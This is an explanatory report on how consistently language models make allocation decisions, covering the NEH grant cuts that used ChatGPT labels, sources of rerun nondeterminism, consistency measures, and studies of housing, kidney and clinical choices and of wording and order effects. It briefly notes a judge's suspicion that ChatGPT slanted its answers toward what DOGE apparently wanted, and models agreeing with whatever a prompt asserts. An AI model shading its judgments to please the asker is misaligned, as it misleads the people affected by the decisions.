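# Consistency of Large Language Models in Allocation Decisions, and Whether Combining Models Reduces Variance

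## What counts as an inconsistent decision?

Large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Public bodies and firms have begun to try them on allocation decisions, which settle who among several claimants receives a good that cannot go to all of them, such as a flat, a donated kidney, a research grant or a job interview. A decision is inconsistent if it changes when nothing relevant to the claim has changed. This can happen when someone sends the same question again, rewords it, or puts it to another model. One proposed remedy is to combine several answers, or several models, into a single decision. Whether this helps depends on the kind and size of the inconsistency.

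### The humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. Officials were allocating cuts, and most of the choices were made by two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump had created that year. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the cancellations unlawful. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* describes how the selection worked.

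NEH staff had first rated grants for links to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox of DOGE then gave ChatGPT short descriptions, taken from a spreadsheet, of grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". For each one he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested an answer of fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, says 1,162 descriptions were submitted this way.

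Fox merged the answers with the staff ratings. In total, 1,057 grants carried a DEI label, and McMahon found that they lost their funding on that basis alone. Some of the labels are hard to follow. ChatGPT connected DEI with a new edition of ancient Roman laws and with old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also gave opposite answers on two discussion programmes about veterans. It answered yes for the one on Chinese American veterans and no for the one for veterans and residents of West Texas, explaining that the latter "focuses on veterans".

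The government argued that any discrimination in the labels came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and noting that the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's answer. The ruling is based on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority. It orders the government to rescind the termination notices but does not require it to pay the money immediately.

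Inconsistency was not among the grounds. The case is evidence that officials have used a language model in this way, but not of how often ChatGPT would have changed its answer if Fox had asked again. ChatGPT gave different answers for the veterans' programmes, but their descriptions also differed, and it might have given the same answer for each every time. A changed answer would not always have changed the outcome either. A yes kept a grant off the list of those to be saved, but a no gave little protection. DOGE also cancelled hundreds of grants without a DEI label, and only about 40 awards from the Biden years survived.

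### Where the variation comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token that could come next, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters the draw. The program divides each score by the temperature before the conversion, so that the probability of token *i* is

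*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *z*ᵢ is the token's score and *T* the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "No" 30%. At 0.5 the split becomes 84 to 16, and at 2 it becomes 60 to 40. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks "Yes" every time (in practice, even that setting does not guarantee identical answers).

With a prompt like Fox's, the model states its decision in the first word and then writes an explanation to fit it. Many current models write out some reasoning first, so chance can enter earlier, because a different line of reasoning may lead to a different decision. A low temperature also hides close calls, because the model gives the same "Yes" whether it assigned that answer a probability of 51% or 99%.

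Rerun variation is the difference between a model's answers when it gets the same prompt more than once. In the NEH case, Fox could have measured it by submitting the whole spreadsheet twice and comparing the two columns of answers.

Prompt variation comes from changes of wording, order or format that leave the facts of the case unchanged, such as offering "No" before "Yes" or placing the description above the question. A fair test must also keep the meaning of the question fixed. Even removing "at all" from Fox's prompt would set a stricter test, so some answers should change. The court papers contain a possible example of prompt variation. ACLS's version of the prompt ends with a sentence, missing from McMahon's quotation, that bans the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", yet answers quoted in the ruling use both. Either ChatGPT failed to follow the instruction or Fox added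 it partway through, in which case he used a slightly different prompt for some grants.

Between-model variation is the difference in decisions between models given the same prompt and case. An applicant has no influence over which company's model an office buys, and usually would not know which one it was.

A provider can replace the model behind a product without announcing the change or renaming the product. An office that repeats its March prompts in June may then believe it is measuring variation between reruns when it is comparing two different models. Unless someone recorded the exact version each time, nobody can tell afterwards which of these the office measured.

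### How to measure it

Four measures cover most of what researchers report. The first is for yes/no decisions, the second for repeated answers to one case, the third for rankings, and the fourth for agreement between two deciders.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of cases whose decision changes when something irrelevant to the case changes | Swapping the order of the answer options changes 8 decisions in 100: 8% |
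| Entropy of repeated answers | How evenly the answers to one case spread over the options: −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each option's share | Ten yeses give 0 bits, nine yeses and one no give 0.47, five of each give 1 |
| Spearman rank correlation | How closely two rankings of the same claimants match, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | Two rankings of five people that differ only in who is second and who is third: 0.9 |
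| Kappa (chance-corrected agreement) | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | Two models agree on 90% of cases where chance alone would give 68%: 0.69 |

Each of these measures can mislead. A flip rate grows with the number of reruns. If a model answers yes to a case nine times in ten, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, while ten runs will include at least one no 65% of the time. Two published flip rates are therefore comparable only if the researchers counted flips in the same way. Rank correlation can be as high as 0.9 even when the allocation changes. If there are two places for the five people in the example, the swap gives one place to a different person.

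Raw agreement overstates consistency when models reject most applicants. Suppose two models each accept 20 applicants out of 100. If both chose at random, they would still agree on about 68 applicants, nearly all of them rejected by both. If they agree on 90, then 15 of the 20 applicants that each model accepts are the same. Kappa, at 0.69, reflects this overlap better than the 90% agreement rate does.

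### Variance and shared error

All four measures compare answers with each other, not with the correct answer, so a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

Suppose a housing office has a points rule under which a certain applicant should score 70. One model, run three times, returns 64, 70 and 76. Another returns 60, 60 and 60. Variance is the spread of scores for one case around their average, calculated as the mean of the squared deviations. For the first model it is 24, and for the second it is zero. The usual summary of total error adds the two components:

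mean squared error = variance + (average error)².

This comes to 24 + 0 for the first model and 0 + 100 for the second. The second model would score better on a test of consistency alone, even though it does this applicant far more harm.

This distinction determines what an ensemble, which combines several model outputs into one decision, can do. Averaging the first model's three scores recovers the 70, but averaging even three hundred scores from the second still gives 60. Averaging does not remove shared error, the part of the error that all members of an ensemble have in common. Reruns of one model share that model's consistent errors. Different models may also share errors, for instance if they all mark down applicants who describe their circumstances in clumsy English.

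A prompt can also introduce a shared error. McMahon thought it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. Her suspicion is untested, but if it is right, a majority vote over a hundred reruns would have had the same slant as a single run while seeming more certain.

### Error where no answer is correct by nature

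The housing example was easy because a points rule fixed the answer. Many allocations have no correct answer to look up, such as whether a biography deserves a grant more than a museum exhibit does. In those cases, a decision can be an error only relative to a standard that somebody has chosen.

The clearest standard for judging a decision is an adopted rule. If the policy ranks families with children ahead of single adults, a decision that puts the families behind is an error, whatever one thinks of the policy. Another standard is a later outcome, such as whether a transplanted organ still works after five years or a new employee does the job well. Outcomes are facts, but they are usually known only for the people who were chosen. The third standard is the judgment of a panel of experts, which grant-makers mostly rely on. Panel members disagree with each other, so some of a model's apparent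 errors would disappear if a different panel judged them.

The NEH case had almost no standard. The criterion "Relates at all to DEI", with DEI undefined, excludes so little that almost any yes could be defended as literally correct. The closest equivalent to a panel was later sworn testimony from Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman at the time, who disagreed with several of the labels. He said that one, attached to a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps, "mischaracterizes the grant". His testimony is one person's view of a few examples, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

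Inconsistency implies a minimum error rate, even when nobody knows the right answer. If a yes/no question has one correct answer under the chosen standard, and a model answers yes in 70 runs and no in 30, at least 30 of the 100 answers are wrong. But consistency does not imply accuracy, because a model with a flip rate of zero could be wrong every time.

### Why the cut-off matters

The cut-off is the score or rank at which the available places run out. Suppose 100 applicants compete for 20 places, and a model's average scores for them are spaced one point apart, from 100 for the strongest down to 1. The cut-off falls between the 20th applicant, with 81 points, and the 21st, with 80. Suppose also that on any single run, each score can differ from its average by up to three points in either direction.

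Two applicants can swap ranks only if fewer than six points separate them, so nobody can rise or fall more than five ranks. The drift can therefore change the outcome only for the ten applicants ranked 16th to 25th. The first 15 are certain of a place, and the 75 ranked 26th or lower are certain to miss out.

If a rerun replaces three of the 20 winners, six decisions out of 100 change, because three people lose a place and three gain one. The flip rate is 6%, but 15% of the places go to different applicants. Reporting both figures is useful because the flip rate falls as the number of hopeless applications grows, even if the same number of places change. A problem peculiar to allocation is that an applicant whose own score has not changed can lose a place because someone else's score has.

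More applicants are near the cut-off when scores are closer together. If scores drift by the same three points but neighbours are only a fifth of a point apart, nobody is certain of a place any longer, and anyone down to the 49th rank could win one. Whole-number scores on a short scale make this worse. If five applicants get a 9 and forty get an 8, then 15 of the 20 places depend on how the office breaks ties, and a one-point change in either direction would settle the outcome for any one of the forty.

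### The demand for consistency

The ethical argument for consistency is the old principle that like cases should be treated alike. If a person is turned down because "No" came before "Yes" in a prompt, no official could defend that reason. Because the merits did not decide the case, an appeal on the merits does not help much either.

The European Union's AI Act sets a related requirement for "high-risk" systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields concerned, and these fields include many allocation decisions.

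The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in those fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product-safety law. High-risk systems already in use by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

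It is also unclear how much the wording would protect an individual applicant. "In those respects" refers to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system that decides 90% of cases correctly every month, but a different 90% on each rerun, keeps its accuracy steady while flipping individual decisions. Whether that counts as consistent performance probably depends on how courts and standard-setters read "robustness". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness. The article sets no maximum flip rate. Its second paragraph, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, leaves the measurement of accuracy and robustness to benchmarks whose development the Commission is to encourage.

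## Does a model decide the same case the same way twice?

The simplest test of consistency is to send a model the same prompt again. Published results range from almost no changed answers to pairs of rankings that barely resemble each other. Researchers often run these tests at a temperature of 1, but answers can differ even at 0.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero, two runs can differ only if the tokens' scores differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), explains how the scores can change between runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

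An applicant's scores can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software computes long sums. It splits each sum among several cores of the graphics chip when the batch is small, so that none sits idle, and assigns each whole sum to one core when the batch is large. Either method gives the same result every time, but the two results can differ in their last digits because the numbers are added in a different order. A popular explanation is that the cores finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the result was identical every time.

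Some services let users fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, but this does not prevent differences caused by rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the randomness of sampling, and the rounding happens earlier, in the arithmetic that produces the scores.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they change the output only where two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once responses differ by one token, they diverge further because each new token depends on the ones before it.

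A long chain of reasoning is more likely to vary between runs than a one-word answer, because it has thousands of tokens where rounding could change the model's choice. If, on average, one token in a thousand were close enough to a tie for rounding to change it, a 1,000-token answer would contain at least one such token 63% of the time.

When two runs of the same prompt diverge, often only the wording changes and the answer stays the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and found a different answer on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, a flip rate of 2.5%. Small reasoning models can be less consistent. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the accuracy of one such model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), varied by up to 9% with the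 batch size and the number and type of chips.

Engineers can remove this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. Two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang, then adopted the method. *LLM-42* (January 2026) reported that a single request for exact repeatability could still cut the output of a whole batch by 56%.

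Newer methods make output repeatable with less slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) achieves the same repeatability as the original method with 15 to 324% more throughput. Xin and colleagues' system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a major model built with batch-independent arithmetic from the start, and reports almost no overhead.

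An office that runs its own model can therefore have exact repeatability if it keeps the same hardware and software setup. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), outputs matched to the last bit when the chip type, software versions, number format and division of the model across chips all stayed the same. An office that uses a commercial chat service depends on the provider's setup. With exact repeatability, as with a low temperature, repeated runs don't reveal which cases were close calls.

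### The St. Louis homelessness rankings

The most worrying evidence on reruns comes from *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), which used real assessments of people who sought help from homeless services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. The assessments covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Each household had answered between 35 and 54 questions on topics such as where they slept, their health and time in jail. The city's services normally turn these answers into a vulnerability score, the VI-SPDAT.

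The researchers instead showed a model two households' answers and asked which household should get transitional housing, a longer placement with support. The other would get emergency shelter. They kept the data on their own machines to protect privacy, and they used two small models for the ranking, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B.

Comparing every pair of single adults would have taken 52,650 prompts, so the team included each pair with a probability of 0.4. Rank Centrality then turned the choices into a ranking. The method can be pictured as a marker that moves between households, always from the loser of a comparison to one of the households that beat it. The households where the marker spends the most time rank highest, so a win over a strong household counts for more than a win over a weak one. The team ran this procedure twice with each model and compared the two rankings. The table gives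 the Spearman correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.48 (0.39 to 0.56) |
| Families | 0.13 (0.05 to 0.20) | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.34) |
| Young people | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.28) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

These correlations are very low. Suppose there is housing for the top fifth of the list, and the underlying scores follow a bell curve. At a correlation of 0.48, about 43% of those selected in the first run would be selected again in the second. At 0.03, 21% would be, compared with 20% in a lottery.

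The apparent reasons for the rankings also changed. Pokharel and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find which questionnaire answers raised or lowered a household's rank. In Llama's first ranking of families, moving from couch to couch had by far the largest effect, and living in a car counted very slightly against a family. In the second, living in a car had the largest positive effect.

Besides being noisy, Llama's rankings correlated negatively with the official VI-SPDAT score in all three groups and in both runs, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.20. If that score is the standard, this is a consistent error, and averaging more runs would not have removed it. Critics say the score is biased and oversimplifies complex needs, but it predicted which single adults had actually received intensive housing help better than Llama or DeepSeek did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and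 1 is perfect, it reached 0.69, against about 0.62 for Llama and 0.52 for DeepSeek. For families and young people, neither the score nor the models did much better than guessing.

### How much came from drawing different pairs?

Each run used a fresh draw of pairs, so the two rankings would have differed somewhat even if no answer had changed. The published correlations reflect both the different draws and any changes in the answers, but a rough calculation can separate the two effects.

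Each single adult took part in about 130 comparisons per run. If a model's choices followed one fixed order of need, that many comparisons would locate each person quite precisely, and the two runs would correlate at about 0.99. If the model always gave the same answer for the same pair but its answers followed no order, as if each had been decided by a single coin toss, the runs would correlate at about 0.4, because about 40% of the pairs in one run also appear in the other. A model with fixed answers should therefore produce a correlation between 0.4 and 0.99.

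Five of the six correlations are below 0.4, which is too low to be explained by drawing different pairs, so many answers almost certainly changed between runs. The sixth, DeepSeek's 0.48 for single adults, could come from answers that stayed the same but followed hardly any order, which would be no more reassuring.

It is less clear why the answers changed. The paper doesn't report the temperature, so random sampling may be the cause. If the two households swapped places in the prompt between runs, a model that favours whichever comes first would have changed its answer even without randomness. DeepSeek's replies were so wordy that the team used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract the choice, which could also have introduced errors.

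The same paper also reports much more consistent results. Pokharel and colleagues gave eight other models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, ten pairs of households from an earlier experiment and repeated each prompt ten times. The models nearly always chose the same household when given the same pair again, although they often favoured the needier household in one pair and the less needy one in the next. The paper's description of models as "extremely inconsistent" between runs fits only the ranking experiment.

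Both the models and the task differed between the two tests. Among the models given the ten pairs, those of known size had at least 27 billion parameters. The pairs came as short tables with facts such as income, disability and number of children, while the ranking prompts contained two long questionnaires, often with answers missing. The team did not try the small models on the short tables or the large ones on the questionnaires, so we can't tell whether size or task made the difference.

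### Steady answers to medical dilemmas

Other studies, mostly in medicine, have also found that larger models give steady answers. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a test of 50 clinical dilemmas. Each offers two medically reasonable recommendations that serve different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go. A language model drafted 110 cases from published ones, and physicians rejected 60 and edited about half of the rest. Only some of the cases concern scarce goods, such as organs.

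Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times at a temperature of 1. For 11 of them, all ten answers agreed in at least half of the cases (a median entropy of zero). Half of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave the same answer all ten times in at least three quarters of the cases. The median model gave the same answer nine or ten times in 82% of cases.

Ten runs can miss a model's rare changes of answer. A model that gives the less common answer 5% of the time will still give the same answer in all ten runs in 60% of tests.

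The researchers put the same dilemmas to 25 physicians in the United States, who disagreed sharply. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The median entropy of their answers was 0.855 bits, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. Agreement corrected for chance, measured with a version of kappa for more than two deciders, was only 0.24. Each physician answered each case once, so these figures measure disagreement between physicians and don't show that physicians are less consistent than models. A physician asked the same question repeatedly might have given the same answer every time.

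Models' answers did not, on average, vary more on the cases that divided physicians. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' averaged −0.005 and never exceeded 0.29. A hospital that ran each case through a model several times and sent only those with inconsistent answers to a human would therefore miss many of the decisions physicians disagree on most.

The pattern is similar for kidney allocation. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked which of two patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependants, should receive the only available kidney. They gave each model 14 such choices, 60 times each, again at a temperature of 1. Llama-3.3-70B departed from its usual choice in 0.24% of answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the least consistent of eight models, did so in 6.19%. At those rates, two runs would disagree on at most 0.5%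 of the choices for Llama and 12% for Claude. Among human participants, 17.31% of answers went against the majority, but this figure again measures disagreement between people, not how consistently one person answers.

Nine of the 14 choices were fairly simple, because the patients differed in only one respect. The researchers also tried temperatures of 0 and 2. For most models, the preferred patient changed in the same two scenarios, where one patient had one extra drink a day or one extra dependant. This is consistent with close calls causing most of the changes.

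Some models also had few close decisions to make. In a further set of comparisons, both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health, while Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People also tended to favour younger patients, but could prefer an older one if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. A model that chooses by one attribute alone will be very consistent, so some of the consistency in this study probably comes from leaving out things that people weigh.

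### Coin flips and lotteries

A model might give steady answers simply because the prompt forces a choice. Dickerson and colleagues checked this by adding the option to flip a coin. People used it across most of the scenarios. The models hardly ever did, and other ways of expressing indecision, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney", were also rare. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin more often than the other models, but still much less than people did. (Further training on human choices made several models indecisive more often, though frequently in the wrong cases.)

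Three of the same researchers later got the opposite result. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Seven ran both with and without a reasoning mode, making 19 configurations. In one experiment, the models decided which of two patients would get a kidney. The patients were identical except that one used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. The models could choose either patient or decide randomly. They chose the random draw in 82.6% of answers, and most configurations did so nearly every time. Of the human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without that history.

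The results of the two experiments are compatible. In the earlier one, the patients differed in age and other attributes that many people consider relevant, and the models chose a patient. In the later one, the patients differed only in past behaviour, which the models rated as an unfair basis for the decision. When the researchers renamed the random option "flip a coin", the five models they retested still chose it 73.5% of the time, so the wording does not explain the difference between the experiments.

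The flip rate misses variation in outcomes when a model chooses a lottery. A model that answers "decide randomly" ten times out of ten has a flip rate of zero, but the patient who gets the kidney may change from one draw to the next. Unlike an accidental flip, though, a lottery gives both patients a known and equal chance.

Besides choosing, the models in the same study rated the patient's responsibility and related questions on five- or seven-point scales. Depending on the question, a typical configuration gave its most common rating in 63 to 84% of ten reruns. Hosseini and colleagues describe this as fairly uniform, which it is for a study of moral attitudes. But when many applicants in an allocation are close to the cut-off, a rating that changes in a fifth or a third of runs could change many outcomes.

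### What goes with stability

How consistently a model decides depends heavily on whether the prompt states a rule. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, asked models to pick one of five options for two people with different tastes. In one case, the first person rated option C at 1 and option D at 4, while the second rated them 9 and 4. C has the highest total, 10 against D's 8, but D is better for the less satisfied person, whose rating would be 4 instead of 1.

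Du built 250 such conflicts and sent each prompt twice without saying which principle to use. The choice changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.0% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the prompt named the principle, the three models chose the correct option in all 1,500 trials. The ratings and arithmetic were the same in both tests, so the variation came from choosing a principle. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most consistent of the three, also came closest to having a default. In the main experiment with invented ratings, it chose the highest total in 95.5% of the cases where it committed to an option.

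This was a joint choice, not an allocation, but many allocation policies leave the same kind of gap. A housing policy, for example, may tell officials to consider both need and likely benefit without saying what to do when they conflict. If a model decides such a case again, it can apply a different principle as well as reach a different decision.

The evidence that consistency depends on the model is weaker than the evidence that it depends on the task. Very small models were the least consistent, but only on long questionnaires. Newer models are not necessarily more consistent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 changed their decisions more often in Du's test than the much older Llama-3.3-70B did on kidney allocation, although Du deliberately chose hard cases.

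Longer reasoning could make a model's answers less consistent, because more tokens are sampled at random, but it may also lead to the same conclusion by different routes. In the test by Hosseini and colleagues, the reasoning mode made answers slightly more uniform on average. The models chose the random draw in 88.0% of answers with reasoning and 81.5% without it. Most of the change came from two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the kidney to the patient without the habit in 32.8% of answers when it did not reason first, and in 1.7% when it did.

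Of these studies, only the one from St. Louis ranked a large pool of real claimants, and it used two small models. A model that changed fewer of its answers would probably produce much more stable rankings, because a household's position depends on many comparisons and a few random changes largely cancel out. Suppose a model compared the same pairs of single adults twice and changed 5% of its answers at random. If its choices otherwise followed a clear order, a typical person would move by about six places out of 325. That is far less movement than in the study, but it is enough to change who gets the last few homes.

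## How much do wording, order and format change the decision?

Officials who apply the same policy to the same applicants rarely type identical prompts. One may ask who should get a flat, another may ask whom to turn down, and a third may list the applicants in a different order. In recent tests, plain rewording changed few decisions, sometimes barely more than rerunning the same prompt did. Negating the question, reordering the candidates or changing the answer format often changed many more.

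### Rewording or new evidence?

A changed decision counts as prompt variation only if the facts of the case stayed the same. "She can't climb stairs" and "she is unable to use stairs" should lead to the same decision. "Her doctor confirms that she can't climb stairs" adds evidence, so a different decision may be reasonable. It is not always clear whether two versions state the same facts. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers do not prove that a model has failed if people could reasonably read the two versions differently.

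Chandak and colleagues tested rewordings of their clinical dilemmas and, as a safeguard, included a change that should alter the answer. They reworded the phrases that expressed each value, at five levels of intensity, and gave every version to three leading models ten times. On average, fewer than 9% of answers differed from a model's usual choice. This was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% in plain reruns, although there may still be a modest effect. When the researchers reversed the values, so that a patient who had wanted treatment A now wanted B, the rate rose sharply, so the models' steady answers were evidently not the result of ignoring the text.

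*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on small dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. In 262 pairs of prompts, rewording similarly did not reliably change how often the models put the dog, or its equivalent in other dilemmas, first.

Larger rewrites may have larger effects. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that models became more sensitive to harmless paraphrases as more tokens were changed, while Chandak and colleagues found almost no trend as the rewording became more intense. To be safe, a researcher testing whether an applicant's gender affects the decision should compare the effect of changing it with the effect of a harmless edit of the same size.

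### Blame in everyday disputes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested the widest range of changes in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, a study of moral verdicts. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. The researchers had another model rewrite each post in 11 ways, and they also changed the format of the request for a smaller sample.

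| Change | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Three identical runs that did not all agree | 8.3% |
| Surface edit | A different time of day, or one sentence removed | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | The same story told in the third person | 24.3% |
| Order of reply | Explanation first, then verdict | 22.8% |
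| Place of instructions | In the system prompt, which precedes the user's message | 22.5% |
| No instructions | The dilemma alone, with no verdicts to choose from | 55.0% |

Surface edits probably had a small effect beyond noise, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat them as no worse than noise. The first two rows are not quite comparable, because the 8.3% counts every case in which any of three runs differed. A single new run would disagree with the majority of those three less often than that.

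The persuasion edits add information that could count as evidence. Reports that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, which may be a sensible response. Claims of innocence backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points.

The effect of changing the viewpoint is harder to justify, because two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts, covering all the types of edit, and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. However, the researchers also adapted their instructions to the style of each version, so the narration may not explain the whole 24.3%. Many of the changes mattered to the person asking, since 58% of changed verdicts across all the rewritten posts switched between blaming the narrator and clearing them.

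Edits were more likely to change a verdict when the model's answers also varied across reruns. The researchers ran 200 of the dilemmas 15 times each and measured how evenly the answers were split. Where a model answered almost identically every time, the predicted chance that an edit would change the verdict was about 0.15 to 0.25, depending on the model. Where its answers varied about as much as a ten-to-five split, the chance was 0.35 to 0.55. An office could therefore use reruns to find some of the verdicts that an edit would change, but it would miss many others, because edits can also change the steadiest answers.

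### Negated questions

Negation is a cleaner test than paraphrase because the answers to a statement and its negation must be opposite. Anyone who thinks an insurance policy covers John must reject the statement that it does not cover him.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine ways. They were interested in US courts, where at least one federal judge has consulted language models about the ordinary meaning of words such as "landscaping". One prompt asked whether the model agreed that the policyholder was covered, and another asked whether it agreed that the policyholder was not covered. Between these two prompts, the share of disputes in which the model found the policyholder covered shifted by 44 percentage points for Llama-70B and 46 points for the version trained to follow instructions. The latter agreed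 that the policyholder was not covered in the great majority of cases when asked the negated question, so a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt asserts may explain much of its shift.

Fifteen models each judged 138 disputes under nine wordings of the question. The judgment stayed the same under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs. This standard is demanding because one wording was a double negative, which people also find difficult. GPT-4 was the most consistent, giving the same judgment under at least eight wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. Most of the other models were small, and six of the 15 gave the same answer to at least 92% of the disputes when asked the plain yes/no question. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much wording affects current models.

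Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with an interest in the outcome rewords a question until the model gives the desired answer. An official making an allocation could do this undetected if the file contains only the last prompt, because the applicant would not see the earlier attempts that gave a different answer.

### The order of the candidates

A prompt that compares two people has to list one of them first, and this order can affect the decision. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between two candidates for benefits such as a donated organ, a mortgage, a rented home or a promotion. In almost 24,000 decisions about a man and a woman, the models chose the candidate listed first 57.2% of the time. Being listed first instead of second raised a person's chance of being chosen by about 14 percentage points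 on average. The effect of gender was about as large, with the models choosing the woman 56.4% of the time.

The effect varied between models, and it was weak or absent when being selected was bad for the person, as in layoffs or evictions. Rozado used different scenarios for good and bad outcomes, so we can't tell whether the weaker effect came from the type of outcome or from the scenarios themselves.

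Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, studied order effects in choices like those made in hiring and university admissions. A candidate's position usually affected the choice more than gender did, and it could lead a model to pick a strictly worse candidate. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), the prompts were meant to give a target candidate a 50% chance, but GPT-4, an earlier model, often gave probabilities close to zero or one, and the result depended on which of six orders the candidates appeared in.

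Tie-breaking may explain some order effects, but not the strictly worse choices that Yin and colleagues observed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that a model forced to choose between options it values equally may express its indifference by always taking the first, or always the second. It also found that order effects become rarer as models grow. Breaking ties by position can still be unfair. If an office lists applicants alphabetically, a model that gives every tie to whoever is listed first will favour the same people each time, whereas a lottery would not.

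The direction of an order effect can change with the answer format, so an office cannot assume that being listed first is always an advantage. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order effects were mostly small, but gpt-5-mini moved up to 15.8 points towards the first-listed option when it restated its view freely, and up to 23.3 points towards the last-listed option when it had to answer yes or no.

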